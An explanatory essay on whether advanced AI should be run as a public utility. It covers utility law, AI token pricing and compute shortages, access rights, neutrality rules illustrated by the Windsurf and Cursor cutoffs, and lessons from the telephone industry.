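# Running advanced AI as a public utility and sharing its gains

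## What a public utility is and what AI companies sell

A public utility is a business that supplies an essential service under special legal duties on access, price and reliability. The usual examples are electricity, water and sewerage. A growing number of executives, lawyers and politicians say artificial intelligence (AI) belongs on the list, or soon will. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described a future in which people get intelligence the way they get electricity or water. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos that every country should treat AI like electricity or roads, according to Nvidia's own account, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*.

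People who compare AI to a public utility mean different things. Executives usually mean that AI would be available everywhere and bought by the unit. Lawyers are more likely to mean that AI companies would have a utility's duties, such as serving every customer on fair terms. Many people in both groups add that the public should get a share of the money AI earns.

### What makes a business a utility

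Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who co-wrote a textbook on public utility law, summarises the field in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). The law is older than pipe and wire networks and covers many other kinds of business. Lawmakers have at various times applied its principles to railroads, airlines, telegraphs, broadcasters, banks, wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. They added businesses that resembled those already covered, without ever having a checklist, and Sitaraman identifies the resemblances that recur.

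A utility is usually an input to many other activities. Most people want electricity for what it powers, such as a lamp or a lathe. AI fits this description, since the same model can draft a contract, write software and explain a school exercise.

Utilities also tend to sell services, which customers cannot resell to one another as they can goods. A manufacturer who dislikes one mill's price for steel can buy from a dealer's stock, but a farmer whose only railroad refuses his grain cannot buy transport from another of the railroad's customers. Sitaraman sees this as the source of the provider's power over its customers. AI fits this pattern only partly. A company that keeps its model on its own computers and sells access is selling a service. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is more like a good because the developer cannot cut off a customer who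 already has a copy.

The last shared feature is some limit on competition, and Sitaraman lists several kinds. One is natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than two or more could, or natural oligopoly, where a few firms are most efficient. Another is a network effect, where a service becomes more valuable as more people join it, as the telephone did. A firm may also have what he calls a functional monopoly, where rivals exist but a particular customer has no alternative at the point of sale or would find switching too costly. Finally, some services work only if providers connect with one another, as national postal services must. Any one of these limits is enough, so a finding that AI is not a natural monopoly would not by itself exclude it from the family.

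The word "essential" in the usual definition is harder to define, because a service can become essential over time. Chen (2026) writes in *Access to Generative AI* that access to a new technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people can no longer take a meaningful part in society without it. Electricity, for example, started as a luxury and became a necessity. How close AI is to being essential is a matter of judgement, and the answer differs between, say, a software firm and a retired bus driver.

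Utility law has also done more than hold down household bills. Sitaraman's list of its purposes includes building a network across a whole territory, keeping the service running, and stopping a provider from favouring one business customer over another. Some of these goals helped the regulated industry grow. This mix of purposes explains why some writers describe utility law as a way to fight monopoly while others see businesses using regulation for their own benefit.

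### Who owns utilities

None of these features depends on who owns the utility. The US Energy Information Administration, in *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019), sorts American electric utilities into three types. Investor-owned utilities belong to shareholders. Publicly owned utilities belong to a federal, state or city government, or to a special district that residents voted to create. Cooperatives are not-for-profit and belong to their customers.

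All three forms of ownership are common among US electric utilities. In 2024, investor-owned utilities served 66.2% of electricity customers, publicly owned ones 15.0% and cooperatives 13.2%, according to the American Public Power Association's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report*. But publicly owned utilities are the most numerous, at 1,998, compared with 859 cooperatives and 174 investor-owned utilities. Investor-owned utilities average about 650,000 customers each, while the typical publicly owned one is a small-town department with about 13,000.

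The mix of utility owners has changed with technology and money. According to the Energy Information Administration, cities ran most electric utilities around 1900. Then larger power stations and longer transmission lines made small plants uneconomical, and many cities sold their utilities to investor-owned companies. Those companies mostly did not serve the countryside, where only a tenth of homes had electricity in the mid-1930s. Farmers formed cooperatives to supply these areas after Congress created a federal loan programme in 1936.

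"Utility" refers to a company's legal duties, "monopoly" to the number of sellers, and "nationalised" to the owner, though people use the three words almost interchangeably. Airlines and trucking companies came under American utility law while competing with one another. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the smallest computer chips, but it is neither a utility nor state-owned. A national postal service belongs to the state but competes with private couriers for parcels. A single industry can also include both monopoly and competition. About one in ten American electricity customers buys power from an outside supplier and uses the local utility only for delivery, so the utility has a monopoly on delivering the power but not on selling it.

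Ownership decides who gets any surplus. An investor-owned utility pays dividends to shareholders, while a cooperative reinvests its surplus or credits it to its members, who are also its customers. Ownership can also affect how much outside regulation a utility faces. Idaho's utility commission, for example, regulates investor-owned companies but not cooperatives or city-run utilities.

### The layers of the AI industry

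"AI" covers several products from different kinds of companies, and Sitaraman treats the choice of which part to regulate as one of the two big questions in applying utility law to it. The law article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the supply chain into four layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. Huang's "five-layer cake" adds energy as a fifth layer at the bottom.

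| Layer, from the bottom | What it supplies | Companies that work mainly there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that carry out the calculations | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture), ASML (machines for manufacture) |
| Data centres and cloud | Computing capacity, storage and network connections for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Models | Trained systems, which customers reach online or download | OpenAI, Anthropic |
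| Applications | Products built on a model for a particular use | Abridge (medical note-taking) and a great many startups |

Google belongs in several rows because it designs its own chips, runs a large cloud business, trains frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) and puts them into its own products. OpenAI belongs in two, since ChatGPT is an application built on OpenAI's models.

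The lower layers are concentrated in a few companies. Worldwide spending on cloud services reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to market data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Those figures cover all uses of the cloud, not only AI. Compute is the computing capacity used to build and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

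These markets are concentrated but still changing. *An Antimonopoly Approach* put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at between 80 and 95 percent around 2024. By the end of 2025 Google was the largest owner of AI compute, a lead Epoch AI attributes to chips of Google's own design. Google now also sells systems built on those chips to outside customers, as Haranas reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent*. Model developers are also becoming cloud providers. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI, both entered the top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator who wrote rules for "model companies" or "cloud companies" would find some firms in both groups.

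### One request, from phone to bill

Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks a chatbot to write to her landlord. The application on her phone sends the request to a data centre, where software splits the text into tokens, the small units in which providers measure and bill AI use. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, spread across the memory of several chips. It uses the tokens to calculate which one should come next, adds that to the text, and repeats the calculation. After a few hundred rounds, the letter is finished and is sent back to the phone.

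Running a finished model for a user is called inference. Before that, the developer trains the model, spending months of computing time adjusting its parameters until it produces useful text. Training is a large cost that the developer pays once per model, while each inference request adds a cost.

The tenant probably sees no price per letter, because she uses a free version or pays a flat monthly subscription. A business that builds its own letter-writing product on the same model connects through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to use another) and pays for each input and output token. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request of 60 tokens would cost 0.012 cents and a reply of 400 tokens would cost 0.4 cents, for a total of about 0.41 cents. The model company in turn pays a cloud provider for time on the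 chips, unless it owns them. The owner of the chips has paid the chip designer and pays the electricity company every month.

What the price has to cover in the long run follows from the two kinds of cost:

*average cost per request = training cost ÷ number of requests + inference cost per request*

If training cost $1 billion and each request used 0.2 cents of computing, a model that answered 10 billion requests would cost 10.2 cents per request. At 100 billion requests, it would cost 1.2 cents per request. Telephone networks have the same cost structure, as David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, pointed out in a 2024 essay, *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* A telephone network costs billions to build, but each extra call costs little.

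The second term is easy to underrate, however. Copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, whereas every AI reply occupies expensive chips for as long as it takes to compute. *An Antimonopoly Approach* includes an estimate, from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 eight-chip servers to offer ChatGPT to all users of its Bing search engine. At the $200,000 per server quoted then, the hardware for inference alone would cost $4 billion. The figures are long out of date, but AI is still closer to electricity than to software in that more use requires more equipment.

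Lawrence also saw limits to the comparison with older utilities. A telephone network carries what one person says to another, but a model produces the content itself, so its provider influences both whether the customer receives something and what she receives. Kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, while two models given the tenant's request may write quite different letters, and one of them may get the law wrong. Models also become outdated faster than networks. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while a telephone company might upgrade its technology once in that time. The developer has to earn back the cost of training before customers switch to a better model, its own or a rival's.

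### Supplying AI and sharing its gains

The debate about AI as a utility conflates two questions. The first is how people get AI and what they pay for it, and the second is who receives the wealth it creates. The second question matters most to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, because AGI might shrink wages while making the owners of AI rich.

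There are three main positions on how AI should be supplied. Private companies could keep selling it by the token or by subscription at prices they choose. Governments could leave the companies in private hands but impose utility duties on them, such as a nondiscrimination rule, which requires a firm to serve similar customers on similar terms. Or governments could provide AI themselves, either as a public option alongside private services or as the only provider. (*An Antimonopoly Approach* adds cooperatives, which are owned by their users, but these have few advocates so far.) The phrase "public AI" can blur the difference between utility regulation and government provision. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), quoted in Lockwood's notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, define it as both publicly owned layers of the industry and utility-style regulation.

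By default, shareholders keep the profits from AI and governments collect the ordinary taxes. A universal basic income (UBI) would instead pay everyone cash regularly, without a means test or work requirement. A negative income tax would also pay cash, but the payment would shrink as the recipient's other income rose. A public wealth fund would hold shares for the state and pass the returns to citizens or public services. Universal basic capital would give each citizen shares or other income-producing assets to own outright. Universal basic compute would allot each person some AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Other proposals would make AI, or services that run on it, free.

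Whether to run AI as a public utility and how to share its gains are separate questions. A country could let AI companies charge what they like and tax them to fund a basic income, or it could nationalise them and spend the surplus on the military. Cities that own electric utilities already face a small version of this choice, since they can keep rates low or charge more and put the extra revenue into the city budget.

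Whether to run AI as a public utility and how to share its gains are connected through the price. An AI service might cost $60 billion a year to provide and earn $100 billion at market prices. If a regulator cut prices to cost, customers would keep the $40 billion difference in proportion to how much they use, so a bank that buys a million times as many tokens as a pensioner would get a million times the benefit. If prices stayed up and the government taxed away the whole $40 billion, it could pay $400 to each person in a country of 100 million, whether or not they use the service. The government cannot do both with the same $40 billion, because a utility that sells at cost has no profit to distribute.

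Cost also depends on which layer of the industry is regulated. A model company that sold strictly at cost would still count what it pays for chips, directly or through a cloud provider, so the chip designer's profit would pass in full into the regulated price. That profit is not small, given that Nvidia reported revenue of $107.6 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2026.

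## AI sold by private companies on a meter

### Altman's case

Private companies already sell AI by the unit, and Sam Altman wants them to do so on a far larger scale. In March 2026 he told BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit in Washington that OpenAI's business, like every other model developer's, would essentially be selling tokens. He described intelligence as a future utility that customers would buy from OpenAI "on a meter", according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He said some customers would pay for a small model that runs only when they need it, while others might spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and one day billions, on a single valuable problem.

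If demand for compute exceeds supply, Altman said, OpenAI either has nothing left to sell or charges so much that AI "kind of goes to rich people". Otherwise society has to decide centrally which uses deserve the limited supply, and he thinks such decisions "almost always go badly". He would rather "flood the market", which is why OpenAI spends so heavily on data centres before it has the revenue to pay for them.

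Selling by the unit has advantages. Nobody has to decide whether writing a wedding speech deserves computing time more than preparing a tax return. Someone who asks one question a week can pay little because they cost the company little to serve. High prices also encourage investors to build more data centres, and the extra capacity brings prices down.

Costs have fallen quickly so far. Altman told the summit that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper since OpenAI released its first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers). He dated that release to 16 months earlier but said he might have the timing slightly wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 he had claimed that the cost of each "unit of intelligence" had dropped more than tenfold a year for five years, and that OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence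 too cheap to meter". Altman's company sells the product he is describing, and his two claims measure different things, but published prices have also fallen a long way.

"Too cheap to meter" comes from a 1954 speech about nuclear power, according to RoboRhythms, and Altman conceded at the summit that for energy it "didn't quite work". Taken literally, the phrase would make his meter pointless, but the two ideas are compatible if older tasks become nearly free while customers keep finding harder ones. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the tenant's letter to her landlord would cost about a fiftieth of a cent, while the billion-dollar problem would still cost enough to need a meter.

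Other executives have been vaguer than Altman, whose version includes a business model. Huang's comparison with electricity and roads was advice to governments about what to build, and his company sells the chips they would need. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* approvingly quotes Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, who describes abundance as putting useful intelligence within people's reach.

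### How companies meter AI now

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the previous version (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days later, costs the same. Output costs more than input partly because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

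Both companies then adjust the basic price based on how the customer uses the service. The largest discount is for caching. If a customer sends the same long document with every request, the provider can store the processed version and charge much less to reuse it. Customers also pay less if they can wait and more if they are in a hurry, much as some electricity companies charge by the time of day.

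Anthropic's *Pricing* includes a worked example of a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The table shows what the same number of tokens would cost on GPT-6.2 Astra at the rates listed in TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

| How the customer buys it | Price |
|---|---|
| Standard | $1.00 |
| Standard, with 40,000 input tokens already in the cache | $0.70 |
| Delayed, with a two-hour window | $0.70 |
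| Delayed, with an eight-hour window | $0.60 |
| Batch (bulk work with no need for a quick reply) | $0.50 |
| Fast | $2.00 |
| Ultrafast | $3.00, rising to $6.00 in March 2027 |

The cached price excludes the charge for storing the text. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same number of tokens would cost 1.25 cents, though so small a model might not be able to do the job.

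The price per token is a poor guide to the total bill. Franzen compares the cost of running models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real software project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it averaged $12.82 per task at its maximum setting for nearly the same score. Fable at maximum effort cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at a cheaper setting.

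The comparison with electricity is weak here. A kettle uses a predictable amount of power, and the electricity company didn't design it. An AI company both sells the tokens and builds the model that determines how many a task takes. Competition gives the company some reason to keep that number down, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. But customers can't easily check whether a long answer was necessary.

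Free and flat-rate plans don't charge by the token. OpenAI makes money from ChatGPT's free tier by showing ads, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*. Flat-rate subscriptions are still metered through usage limits. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of reading cached text from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens and said the model would cost up to 45% less to use. Meanwhile, some subscribers on its Max plan complained on Reddit that they had used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. According to *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), both reports were accurate because the price cut applied only to customers who paid by the token.

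The plan also affects which models a subscriber can use without paying extra. According to claudefa.st (2026), Max subscribers in September could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers had to buy prepaid credits at the business rate to use it.

### Who was served when compute ran short

Altman was partly describing the present when he warned of a shortage. In a post on X, he said severe compute constraints were already making OpenAI and its competitors limit their products and delay new features, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build own AI infrastructure*.

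Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted, the Financial Times reported in June 2026. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several other Google clients faced limits too, but Meta was hit particularly hard. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams. It told staff to use tokens more sparingly and moved work to its own model, Muse Spark. Neither company would comment, so outsiders do not know how Google decided whom to limit, or whether Meta's being a rival affected the decision.

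Altman had described a choice between high prices and central planning. Google's quotas were also a form of planning, by a private seller that did not have to explain its choices. Planning also took place inside companies, where by October executives were personally intervening in fights over computing capacity and which projects should get it first, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026).

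Large customers also paid less to rent chips. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while large ones such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12. Parekh calls this gap a scarcity premium. It disappeared in late November, when the shortage eased and SpaceX cut the small customers' price to about what the large ones were paying. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, and market rents for one of Nvidia's newer chips had fallen 24% since mid-October.

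Some of the scramble may have been over-ordering. Brokers said that AI developers had committed to more servers than they needed and were trying to offload them, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Extra supply ended the small renters' premium without a regulator ordering it, which is good evidence for Altman's remedy. But the change is only a few weeks old, and a surge in demand for a better model could reverse it.

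### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

More supply does not guarantee that everyone can afford it, and OpenAI has a separate proposal for that. In August 2025 its head of policy called for treating access to AI as a right "from which other rights will flow", in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. The "Right to AI" then became part of a twelve-page policy paper in April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In it OpenAI compares access to AI with mass literacy campaigns and with efforts to bring electricity and the internet to remote places, and calls for free or low-cost options, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Workers, small businesses, schools and libraries are among the groups it has in mind, as Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* notes. (The same paper proposes a public wealth fund.)

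The right to AI would not cover every model. OpenAI expects some powerful systems to need safety controls. It therefore wants people to be able to take part in the economy with "access to AI that is useful, affordable" and private, without needing the most powerful models, according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A basic entitlement to AI would give people a weaker product than paying customers use, whereas rural electrification gave farms the same current as the cities.

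For many purposes that may not matter, especially if today's best model becomes cheap within a year or two. It matters more where people use AI against each other. The tenant can write a good letter with a small free model, but that model may not be enough if the dispute goes to court and her landlord's lawyer has a much better one.

OpenAI also does not say who would have an enforceable duty to provide this right. It calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and has offered grants of up to $100,000, plus API credits, for research that develops them. Tech Policy Press is more critical, noting that OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would also have created a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The governor vetoed it. The article acknowledges that a company can oppose a state safety law and still want wider access.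 But the bill specified an institution to provide that access, which the "Right to AI" so far does not.

### The missing duties

The main objection to Altman's analogy is that his description of AI on a meter leaves out two duties of a typical investor-owned electricity company. The company must connect any household in its territory that pays its bills, and it must justify its prices to a regulator. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* describes a hypothetical person who cannot pay an intelligence bill. Critics quoted in Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter* worry that schools, workplaces and governments will come to depend on systems owned by a handful of private companies.

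Gizmodo also reports that Friar once expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for OpenAI's spending on data centres, and that Altman described government as the insurer of last resort. Both later backed away from the idea that OpenAI should be too big to fail. A company with public insurance and no public duties would get a better deal than utilities, which often receive help of this kind, such as a protected territory or a reliable return on investment, but accept duties in exchange.

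Some of the duties would greatly change current practice. Google would have had to give a reason for limiting Meta more than other customers. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and customers who need more than its highest standard usage limit have to contact its sales team. A nondiscrimination rule would restrict such private bargaining.

A duty to serve everyone would be harder to apply to AI unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the model automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, to make it harder for people to build weapons or launch attacks. Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but different safeguards, is available only to vetted users. An electricity company has no comparable reason to ask what a customer will do with the power. A duty to serve AI customers would need an exception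 for dangerous uses, and someone would have to check that companies weren't using the exception to turn away customers they disliked.

Defenders of the private model reply that competition already achieves most of what the duties are meant to achieve. Recent price cuts support them. OpenAI cut developers' prices for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20% in August 2026 (Business Standard, *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%*, 2026). In September it replaced Sol and Luna with better versions at half the price or less. In November Anthropic cut Fable's price to 20% below that of OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI matched it within eight days. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% from late August while rents for one widely used Nvidia chip rose by 48%, so cheaper chips cannot explain the cuts.

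This competition is between companies that make models, and resellers add little to it. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists eight providers offering GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, none of them below OpenAI's price. The reply therefore depends on several companies continuing to make comparable models.

Competition also addresses concerns about price better than concerns about access. When compute is plentiful, a customer turned away by one company can go to another. In a shortage, the other companies may have no spare capacity either, or may prefer larger customers. When Google cut Meta's supply, Meta could fall back on its own model, but a hospital or a small software firm would have had to find another seller with capacity to spare.

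## Private AI companies under public-utility rules

A hospital whose AI supplier cuts it off during a shortage has few rights beyond those in its contract. Supporters of utility law want to give such customers rights by statute while keeping AI companies privately owned. Legislators would decide in advance whom an AI company must serve, on what terms, and which other businesses it may own.

The most thorough case for this approach is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote with Sitaraman. They prefer rules made in advance to antitrust law, which applies after the harm is done and to one company at a time. Antitrust cases can take years, so a startup that loses its model supplier may be out of business before a judge rules. American courts have also narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past four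 decades.

Critics reply that AI changes too fast for rules made in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the products change quickly but the supply chain beneath them stays much the same. Events since their 2023 draft only partly support this. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) cite figures in *AI Neutrality* from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which show OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs falling from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40%. The leader changed within two years, but three companies took 88% of the spending.

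Matt Huber and Holly Buck also want utility regulation, but they start from concerns about safety and jobs. In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), they cite OpenAI's finding that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and they call for a public jobs programme for displaced workers. They suggest that large AI systems could be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access", in a passage that Ramzanali and Rajan quote. Such a duty would help customers facing a powerful supplier, but it would not by itself keep dangerous models from customers who might misuse them.

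### Six tools and the harms they answer

Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers chose different tools to regulate different utility industries. The table shows how six of these tools could apply to AI.

| Tool | Harm it answers | Where it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination | The provider favours its own products, its partners or its largest customers | Chips while they are scarce, cloud, models |
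| Structural separation | The provider uses its power in one business to win in another | Between the cloud and the layers above it |
| Interoperability | Customers can't afford to switch | Cloud platforms and model APIs |
| Licensing | Unfit companies sell AI, or untrained people use it dangerously | Model developers, or users of models and clouds |
| Universal service | Customers who are unprofitable to serve go without | Models and applications |
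| Price control | Everyone pays too much | Cloud and models |

A nondiscrimination rule has to cover price as well as access, because a company that must sell to a rival could otherwise set a price the rival can't afford. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) recount that when American railroads had no such rule, Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate. They compare this to the free or steeply discounted computing that cloud companies give to partner AI labs, on terms that remain largely secret. The rule is hard to enforce because a regulator must either compare how the company treats different customers or wait for complaints from businesses that depend on the company they would be accusing.

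Structural separation is easier to enforce, since a company either owns the forbidden business or doesn't. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying commodities for companies in which they had a stake. *An Antimonopoly Approach* suggests separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a company renting out computing capacity would have no models of its own to favour. The company could still favour one customer over another, so separation works best with a nondiscrimination rule.

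Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) acknowledges that separation also gives up the benefits of integration, which can include greater efficiency and improved safety. Google, for example, would have had less reason to design the chips that now compete with Nvidia's if it had owned no models.

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. Telephone companies had to connect with one another and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that a developer whose product runs on an OpenAI model could move it to a Google one with less rewriting. They also raise the possibility of a far more intrusive rule, which would require rivals to train shared models through federated learning, where each participant keeps its own data but all get the improvements.

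*The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* argues that the law should require sharing only of natural monopolies, and only where customers see little difference between different suppliers' products. McNish uses this test to explain why the law should make Google share its index of the web but let Tesla keep its electric-car chassis. He thinks supporters of "light touch" rules are too optimistic, and would put the shared asset in a separate company under a specialist commission. But he warns that regulation can entrench inefficiency and delay innovation. Today's frontier models would probably not meet his test for required sharing, because customers see differences between them.

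Licensing can apply to the seller or the buyer. Universal service needs a source of funding. An electricity company can spread the cost of a remote farm's power line over all its customers' bills. An AI company could similarly charge paying customers more to cover free users, but competitors would undercut it unless they had to contribute too. Price control is the most intrusive of these rules, and many proposals for AI leave it out.

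Supporters also disagree about which layer of AI to regulate. Nie and colleagues would start with the cloud and put it under the state commissions that already regulate electricity. Computing capacity is easy to measure, and a provider can offer the same service to everyone. Several states have tried to classify Google's search engine and social media sites as common carriers, meaning businesses that must serve everyone on equal terms. According to Nie and colleagues, those efforts ran into legal trouble because search results and feeds differ from user to user. A chatbot's answers do too, so common-carrier rules for models are open to the same objection. However, a rule that covered only the cloud would not have helped Windsurf.

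### How Anthropic cut off Windsurf

Windsurf makes a tool that writes and reviews software. Like most such tools, it depends on models that other companies train, and in early 2025 its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude that Windsurf had adapted. By April 2025 the company was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion.

In early May the press reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed a deal. Less than a month later Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the company's access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the decision more directly at a conference: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

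Ramzanali and Rajan point to another possible motive. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, competes with Windsurf. They have no proof that this influenced the decision, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out, including startups wondering whether they might be next.

Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. The sale to OpenAI then collapsed, which Ramzanali and Rajan attribute partly to Windsurf's concerns about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought what remained. The cutoff damaged Windsurf at a bad moment, but Windsurf survived, and by November 2025 its customers could choose from more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

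### What a neutrality law would require

*AI Neutrality* uses the Windsurf case to argue for a law modelled on net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not favour some internet traffic over other traffic. Its sample bill borrows the central rule from the Communications Act of 1934. The rule would bar a company that offers a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers".

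The access rule would bar the company from withholding a model, or a new version of one, from one customer while selling it to similar ones. The speed rule would bar it from giving some of them slower replies or lower usage limits. The price rule would cover discounts and free trials as well as the listed rate, and the quality rule would cover reliability and uptime. The provider's own products would count as customers, so Anthropic would have to treat Claude Code and Windsurf alike.

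The bill would also ban providers from giving scarce computing capacity first to companies they own, invest in or have partnered with. Providers could not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once, force them to buy an unrelated product, or use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app. They would have to publish their prices, discounts and policies on refusing service.

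The bill would still let providers offer different tiers at different prices, so Anthropic could probably keep its fast and batch rates as long as every similar customer could buy them. It also sets no maximum price, so a company could charge everyone ten times as much without breaking the neutrality rule.

Ramzanali and Rajan say that under such a rule Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off, but their draft bill makes this less certain. Anthropic could argue that a customer about to join its chief rival is not "similarly situated" to the others, and the bill doesn't specify whether ownership by a rival is a fair reason to refuse service. If the reason was limited capacity, the outcome would depend on who the computing power was being saved for. The bill would clearly forbid the cutoff if Anthropic was saving it for Claude Code, but if it was for unrelated customers, a court would have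 to decide whether the choice was reasonable. One more sentence in the bill could settle the question of rival ownership, but establishing how Anthropic meant to use the capacity would require evidence from inside the company.

The bill also covers anyone who offers a foundation model, regardless of company size, so a ten-person startup would have the same duties as Google.

A harder case began on 14 August 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI said it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, based on "our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts" (*Our decision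 on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Fear of a breach of contract is a better reason to cut off a customer than dislike of a competitor, but SpaceX is also OpenAI's competitor, so a regulator would have to work out which reason was the real one.

Competition reduced the harm to Cursor. Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX* reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Cursor's co-founder, and that Anthropic increased the computing power behind Claude on Cursor. Users could still reach OpenAI's models through Cursor with their own accounts. Cursor also had 76 days' notice, whereas Windsurf had at most five. A law requiring only a few months' notice would have spared Windsurf much of the harm, and a regulator could enforce it by checking dates.

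Anthropic's help for Cursor was a business decision it could reverse. Its terms bar customers from building competing products, according to The State of AI, and in January 2026 the company had cut off xAI engineers who were using Claude through Cursor.

### Lessons from the telephone

Supporters of these tools often point to the American telephone industry, where most of them were tried. Before its breakup, AT&T's Bell System controlled more than 85% of local service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the telephone equipment market. It protected its equipment business by forbidding customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) undermined that ban in its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, and the industry later adopted a standard phone jack. The number of equipment companies nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and Lawrence credits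 the change with inventions such as the answering machine and the computer modem.

Then, in a 1982 settlement, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Those companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer that year, but only 58% four years later. After the breakup, patents across the industry became more numerous and more varied. Bell Laboratories, whose researchers had won several Nobel Prizes, produced as many high-quality patents as before, though many people had feared that a breakup would ruin it.

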